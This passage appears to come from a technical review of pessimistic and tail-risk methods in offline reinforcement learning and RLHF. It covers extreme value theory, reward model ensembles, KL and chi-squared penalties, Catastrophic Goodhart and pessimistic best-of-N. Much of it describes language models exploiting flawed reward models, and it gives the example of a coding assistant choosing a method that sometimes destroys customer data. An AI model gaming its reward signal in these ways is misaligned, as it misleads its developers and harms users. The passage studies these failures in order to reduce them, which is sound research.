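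Wan and colleagues' method requires a stated range of rewards, which is 2,001 points here. L is then about 200,000 for CVaR at 1%. With 1,000 records split equally between the two actions and a confidence level of 95%, their basic formula gives R = 0.60 for both. The algorithm deducts about 121,000 from each score, although the largest possible loss is 2,000, and it still picks B. Reducing the deduction to 2,001, the full range of rewards, would take about 3.7 million records.

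A normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation as B would greatly understate B's tail risk. The standard deviation is about 63, so the normal model would put the average of the worst 0.1% of cases at −214 instead of −2,000. Armengol Urpí and colleagues saw a similar failure in a driving simulation, where the car exceeded the speed limit under a competing risk-averse method that assumed normal returns, as it did under a risk-neutral method.

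### Extending the tail beyond the data

*Extreme value theory* uses large losses to estimate how often still larger ones occur. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, applied it to learning a policy. Their method estimates the average of the worst cases in four steps, with losses written as positive costs:

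1. Choose a high threshold *u*.
2. Record by how much each cost above the threshold exceeds it.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses. It has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail.
4. Calculate the average of the worst fraction α of costs from the fitted distribution:

$$\text{CVaR} \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\text{share of costs above } u}{\alpha}$$

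The justification is a 1970s theorem showing that, for a wide range of distributions, excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow this form.

Suppose 10% of costs exceed a threshold of 10, and the fit gives a scale of σ = 5 and a shape of ξ = 0.4. The estimated average of the worst 0.1% of costs is then 129, even if no recorded cost came near that. With ξ = 0.6 the estimate is 332, and as ξ approaches 0 it falls to 38. A modest error in the shape can therefore change the estimate severalfold.

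Davar and colleagues tested the method on a bank that has sold an option on a stock. The bank always offsets its direct exposure to the stock price. It can also buy short-dated options to offset the sold option's *gamma*, which measures how quickly that exposure changes as the stock price moves, but these options are expensive. The policy is a single number, the share of the gamma to offset, and the goal is to minimize the average shortfall in the worst 0.1% of cases.

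In a million simulated price histories for each of several candidate shares, the best share was about 60%, with an average worst-case shortfall of 40.4. The policy was then trained with only 1,000 or 10,000 simulated histories per update. With 1,000, the worst 0.1% is a single history, so an ordinary average of the worst cases depends entirely on that one. The extreme-value method came much closer to the best share than ordinary averaging did, especially with 1,000 histories, but neither method reached it exactly.

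This setting favors the method because the simulator produced fresh histories for every update, and the stock model's heavy but smooth tails made moderately bad weeks resemble very bad ones. The method is also limited to policies with few parameters because it estimates the effect of each one separately.

The method needs a sample with large losses that aren't yet catastrophic, and a tail that keeps its shape beyond them. B's record contains no losses, so there is nothing to fit. When no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the program falls back on the ordinary average of the worst recorded cases, which for B is again 1. Small losses would help only if they came from the same process as the large one. An insurer can learn about severe storms from moderate ones, but storm claims are little help in estimating the chance that a dam fails.

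### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) makes the agent pessimistic about the environment itself. The agent keeps many possible models of its environment and updates their probabilities as it learns. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, then picks the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. A higher threshold makes the agent more pessimistic.

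Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can defer a decision to a mentor, either a person or a trusted program. Over time it defers less often, and in the limit it performs at least as well as the mentor.

The safety guarantee is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability the designers can choose, never cause an *unprecedented event*, meaning an event of a given kind that hasn't happened before. This holds even if the designers never described that event to the agent, though the mentor may still cause one.

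The reasoning resembles the proof of the Bahadur–Savage theorem. Any model of the world has a twin that makes identical predictions until the event happens and then predicts the lowest reward forever. Both models fit the records from before the event equally well, so if the original starts out ten times as probable as its twin, it stays ten times as probable however many of these records the agent sees. If these are the agent's only two models, the original has a probability of 91%. An agent that must consider models with a combined probability of at least 95% therefore has to include the twin, and it will avoid the event.

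This protects against the missing loss only indirectly. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* defines an event by the history so far and the action the agent is about to take. If the history already contains 500 choices of B, choosing B again has many precedents. The loss is a chance result that comes after the choice, so it isn't part of the event. Whether the agent avoids B therefore depends on how much probability it gives to models in which B can lose. If it gives similar weight to models in which A can lose, both actions look dangerous and it will probably defer to the mentor, which helps only if the mentor knows better than the people who produced the data.

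The guarantee also requires the agent to search for the worst case over a very large class of computable models, so the agent is a theoretical design that nobody could run on hospital records. The class must contain the twins, and the prior must give them enough probability for the agent to consider them. The protection therefore depends on the prior, which somebody has to choose before any data arrive.

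### Adding information or limiting the loss

Since the record can't supply the missing loss, the remaining options are to get information elsewhere or to make the loss smaller.

Engineers and banks often simulate rare events. If a simulator of B includes the loss at its true rate, 500 simulated tries are as likely to contain no loss as 500 real ones. *Importance sampling* makes the loss more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. The simulator could produce the loss in 10% of tries instead of 0.1% and count each one as a hundredth of a loss. About 50 of 500 tries would then include the loss, and the standard error of B's estimated average would fall from 2.8 to 0.28, as it would with 100 times as many ordinary tries.

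Davar and colleagues note that someone has to know which conditions to make more common, and that in a complicated portfolio nobody may know which combination of market moves is dangerous. The simulator must also contain the mechanism behind the loss, and a simulator trained only on B's clean record would never produce that loss.

*Stress scenarios* require less. Someone names a possible disaster, such as a loss of 2,000, and works out how unlikely it would have to be for the action to remain worthwhile. B beats a safe 0.5 only if its loss occurs less than about once in 4,000 tries, and 500 records without such a loss aren't enough grounds to believe it is that rare. This method covers only the disasters that someone thinks of.

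A hard cap on losses works even for disasters nobody has thought of, provided it holds when they happen. Suppose a cutoff prevents B from losing more than 80. The clean-record bound from the previous section then puts B's average at 0.52 or higher with 95% confidence, so 500 clean records are enough to prefer B to a safe 0.5. B is in fact better with the cutoff, since its true average is then about 0.92.

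The effect of a cap depends on how the loss is limited. Making the bet 25 times smaller also limits the loss to 80, but it cuts the usual payment to 0.04. B still loses money on average, though the loss is easier to survive. To insure against losses above 80, an insurer who knew the true rate would have to charge at least 1.92 per try to break even, which is more than B pays. The program could infer from that premium that B carries a risk missing from the record.

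## Does pessimism stop a language model from exploiting its reward model?

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a *reward model* to those comparisons. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry formula,

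$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}$$

so a response whose reward *r* is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons.

Training a language model against a reward model learned from comparisons closely resembles offline reinforcement learning. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the comparisons are the fixed dataset. Each prompt gets one response, as in a bandit problem, so errors can't build up through bootstrapping. But the comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and a language model trained to get high scores will tend to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetition, wordiness and exaggerated style as typical results.

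Unlike a hospital, which can't find out offline where a new treatment policy would lead its patients, a language model's developers can generate as many new responses as they want. The developers lack only human judgments of those responses, and they can buy more. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) note in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that collecting new judgments during training reduces over-optimization but is often too expensive.

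### A lower bound on the reward

Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. People have compared A with B 1,000 times, and C with B once. C has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it wins, the best-fitting estimate of C's reward is the highest the program allows, so the program chooses C over A and gets 2 less true reward. The average loss is 0.54, and more comparisons between A and B won't reduce it.

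Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that this kind of failure can persist. In a problem with four responses, choosing by the best-fitting rewards loses at least 0.1 on average, whatever the number of comparisons, *n*. Their pessimistic version, like Bellman-consistent pessimism, scores each policy by the lowest reward that any well-fitting reward function gives it. Its loss on the same problem shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

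Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, which complicates the deduction. Suppose one response has features (1, 1) and another has (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the second feature but not the first, so a lower bound on either response's own reward could be extremely low even after a million comparisons. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract the features of a reference response from those of all the others. They suggest using a common response as the reference, so that the deduction covers only uncertainty about differences from it.

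The general guarantee requires the data to cover the best policy and the reward to be linear in a fixed list of known features. Zhu and colleagues concede that the algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. They suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model serves a similar purpose, but later work undermined this idea.

### Five reward models instead of one

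Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labeled the comparisons, and its scores later counted as the true reward. Coste and colleagues trained five much smaller reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the labels because human judges often disagree at about that rate.

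They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus λ times the variance. They used the combined score for *best-of-N*, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score, and for retraining the language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

With best-of-N, the ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two conservative rules showed no over-optimization even at 12,500 responses per prompt, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the conservative rules only reduced over-optimization, but adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

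Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula,

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

where the average runs over the plausible rewards for one response. A very large β gives the average, and a β near zero gives the lowest score. Keeping only the first two terms of the formula's expansion gives the average minus the variance divided by 2β.

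Suppose four reward models score a response at 3 and a fifth scores it at −1. The average is 2.2 and the lowest score is −1. With β at 1, the variance rule gives 0.92 and the full formula gives 0.54. But if all five models score the response at 3, every rule gives 3, even if the response is terrible.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such agreement is a real problem. They pretrained five language models differing only in random seed, then made five reward models from each by fine-tuning on the comparisons. They did this for three tasks and three model sizes.

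The 25 reward models for each task and size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet on both tasks with human comparisons, two models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses first out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles also worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. On Reddit post summarization, the summaries these ensembles selected beat those of the original language model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models.

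Even in the more diverse ensembles, all the reward models rewarded some of the same bad habits. About 8% of the responses in one comparison dataset were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's responses were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length. On a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

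According to Eisenstein and colleagues, this happens because all the members of an ensemble can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. Ensembles of Q-networks have the same weakness.

Eisenstein and colleagues' results are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, which may be partly due to the choice of judge. In the earlier experiment, the gold model defined the true reward, so if it scored long answers highly, long answers were good by definition. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and two automatic judges. The judge that was not trained on those comparisons detected more reward hacking than the one that was.

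### What later work changed

Some later work reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of their coefficients, and a method that averages the coefficients of several reward models into one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to measure uncertainty with a single trained reward model. Reducing the resources an ensemble needs doesn't remove errors that all its members share.

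Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) address shared errors more directly in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. Their reward model builds each score from a small number of non-negative components, a design meant to suppress irrelevant features such as length and style. They report substantially less over-optimization than with strong alternatives.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measures how unfamiliar a response is by training one network to predict the output of a second, frozen network built from the reward model's internal features. The prediction error should be larger for unfamiliar responses, so best-of-N selection penalizes responses with larger errors. A version without the reward model's features improved little or not at all as N grew.

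Measuring unfamiliarity doesn't rely on disagreement, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the language model from overusing lists. Lists made up 8% of the compared responses, so no single list is unfamiliar. The problem was that the model wrote them far too often.

### The usual penalty

Most RLHF systems already include a behavior constraint. They train the language model π to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_0)$$

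where r̂ is the reward model's score, π₀ is the original language model and β sets the strength of the penalty. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is measured in nats. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) says that this penalty can reduce reward hacking significantly, but that it also restricts what the model can learn.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, treating β log(π/π₀) as the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent over-optimization with DPO and two similar methods, in language models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

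The KL penalty can be very small even when the policy greatly increases the frequency of a rare response. Suppose the original model produces a certain kind of response once in a million times, and the trained model does so 1% of the time. The divergence is

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.08 \text{ nats}$$

If the reward model overrates these responses by 1,000, the average score rises by 10 while the divergence barely increases. Even if the language model produced only these responses, the divergence would be only 13.8.

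The chi-squared divergence for the same 1% shift is

$$\frac{(0.01-0.000001)^2}{0.000001} + \frac{(0.99-0.999999)^2}{0.999999} \approx 100$$

Producing nothing but these responses would bring it to about a million.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a theorem about this weakness. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error.

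The result depends on whether the score has a *heavy tail* under the original model, which means that the chance of a score above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential. If it does, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average score above the target. If usefulness, V, is light-tailed, the heavy tail comes from the errors, and such a policy may be no more useful on average than the original model.

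The proof raises the probability of scores above a high threshold *t* to *c*/*t*, which adds at least about *c* to the average score. Suppose errors exceed *t* with probability 1/*t*² and *c* is 10.

| Threshold | Original probability | New probability | Rise in average score | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 20 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 20 | 0.001 | 100 |
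| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.0001% | 20 | 0.00002 | 100 |

The score rises by the same amount each time while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If the errors were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a policy within 0.08 nats of the original could raise the average error by at most about 0.4.

Chi-squared stays at 100 in this example, but it doesn't protect against every heavy tail. If the probability of an error above *t* were 1/*t*^1.5, chi-squared would also shrink towards zero as the threshold rose. It protects only if the average squared error is finite.

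The theorem shows that bad policies exist within the KL limit, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think a fixed penalty weight will more likely lead to policies with both a high score and a high divergence. They worry more about systems that cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to keep the divergence near a target.

Kwa and colleagues also checked whether the scores from real reward models have heavy tails. The scores that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, but its scores for random text were ambiguous. They then used an optimizer to search for text with an unusually high score. A language model that produced the best text from this search 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise its average score by only 0.026. A stronger search might find text that exploits the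 reward model more, but heavy tails don't seem to explain the reward hacking that people see today.

Light-tailed errors guarantee a good outcome only if they are also independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are in practice. Suppose the reward model makes errors only on mediocre responses. If the errors vary more than the true values do, nearly all the responses with the highest scores will be mediocre. This could explain how a language model gets worse even when no single error is enormous.

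### Replacing KL with chi-squared

Chi-squared has a direct connection to the reward model's accuracy. Let ε² be the average squared error of the reward model on responses from the original model. For any policy π, the average error on its own responses is at most

$$\sqrt{C^{\pi}\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right] = 1 + \chi^2(\pi,\pi_0)$$

In the one-in-a-million example, suppose the error is 1,000 on those responses and zero elsewhere, so ε² = 1. The policy that produces them 1% of the time has C of about 101, which limits its average error to 10.05. Its actual average error is 10. A KL divergence of 0.08 gives no comparable limit.

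Huang and colleagues used this in their 2024 method, χPO, which changes one line of DPO. Where DPO treats β log(π/π₀) as the reward, χPO uses

$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)$$

It also clips extreme values. The extra term adds a chi-squared penalty, the same kind that CQL applies implicitly. The logarithm remains because the derivation requires every response to have nonzero probability.

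Suppose β is 0.02, ordinary responses score 0.5, and a faulty response, which the original model produces once in a million times, scores 1. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the faulty response's odds by *e*²⁵, so it produces almost nothing else. The best policy under χPO's penalty produces the faulty response about 23 times in a million. But χPO would limit the response just as much if it were excellent and deserved its high score.

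The guarantee for χPO depends only on coverage of a single good policy π\*:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of comparisons, Π is the set of policies the language model can represent, R_max is the largest possible reward, and V_max bounds the differences between the rewards that those policies imply. The coverage term uses the average of the ratio π/π₀, whereas the earlier theory used its maximum. For the policy with the 1% shift, the average is 101 and the maximum is 10,000.

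The exponential factor is about 22,000 at R_max = 5. It is this large because a much better response wins almost every comparison, so the size of the difference is hard to estimate from the results. The best β also depends on how well the data cover the best policy, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to choose it from the data. A β chosen without regard to coverage still gives a guarantee, but with C in place of √C. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the method to comparisons with corrupted labels or labels that must remain private.

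Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on only one task, summarizing Reddit posts, so the argument for χPO rests more on theory than on experiments.

### Pessimistic best-of-N

A similar correction can work without retraining the language model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how to choose among sampled responses when the reward model is imperfect. They first show that no selection method can avoid some loss. For any method and any coverage limit C of at least 16 that some policy reaches, there is a problem on which it loses at least

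$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

compared with a policy within that limit. If C is 100 and the reward model's typical error is 0.1, the loss is at least 0.25, however many responses the method samples.

Best-of-N can do about as well as possible if someone chooses N carefully and the original model covers good responses very evenly. As N grows, it eventually gets worse. If the faulty response has the highest score, best-of-N returns it whenever it is among the samples, which happens 0.1% of the time with 1,000 samples and 63% of the time with a million.

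Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses the samples to approximate the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. That policy has the form

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\max\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where the threshold λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method samples responses and accepts each with a probability that depends on how far its score exceeds the threshold. In the example with β at 0.02, λ is 0.48. Ordinary responses keep a weight of 1 and the faulty one gets a weight of 26, so its probability is 26 in a million. More samples make the approximation more accurate but don't raise that limit.

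Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, this method matches the best achievable loss up to constant factors, and that its performance doesn't deteriorate as N grows. They tested it with several language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As N grew, best-of-N first improved accuracy and then reduced it, while the reward model's scores kept rising. With InferenceTimePessimism, accuracy didn't fall, and the scores eventually stopped rising. It also beat best-of-N's highest accuracy in some tests, but not all.

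A chi-squared penalty is less effective against a bad habit that was already common in the original model. If the original model wrote lists 8% of the time and the trained model did so 50% of the time, the chi-squared divergence would be only 2.4. A penalty strong enough to prevent this increase would also prevent many useful changes.

### An overrated response or a dangerous one?

*Catastrophic Goodhart* considers heavy upper tails in the reward model's errors, where a few responses score far too high. A person who read one of these responses could often see that it was bad. A rare disaster is instead in the lower tail of a response's outcomes. A response that risks such a disaster can look good to every judge, and its score can correctly predict their preferences.

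Suppose a coding assistant can clean up a database in two ways. Method A is slow and safe. Method B is faster, but once in 1,000 uses it destroys the customer's data. If the judges have never seen B fail, they prefer it, and all the reward models in an ensemble learn that preference. If the original assistant already used B half the time, an assistant that always uses B has a KL divergence of 0.69 and a chi-squared divergence of 1 from the original, so neither penalty would do much to prevent the switch.

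| Method | Large overestimates of rare responses | Unseen disaster behind a common response |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic reward estimate | Helps if its assumptions about the reward hold | No protection |
| Reward-model ensemble | Helps if the members disagree | No protection |
| KL penalty | Can fail if errors are heavy-tailed | Little protection |
| χPO and pessimistic best-of-N | Limit the damage if the average squared error is finite | Little protection |
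| Upper and lower limits on the reward | Limit the damage | Can hide the size of the loss |

The last row shows that a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but they also describe a stock-trading program whose true profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If its developers clip the rewards, a large loss and a ruinous one receive the same reward, so training doesn't teach the program to prefer the smaller loss.

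Comparisons can fail to reflect the size of a loss even when the data include it. Suppose judges see every result and compare one from B with one from A each time. If B wins 999 of 1,000 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula puts its reward about 6.9 above A's. In the earlier bandit, a single recorded loss of 2,000 in 500 tries made B's average worse than A's. Here the lost database counts as one lost comparison, the same as a typing error would. To account for the size of the loss, the judges would have to compare the methods themselves, knowing how often B fails and how much damage a failure does.
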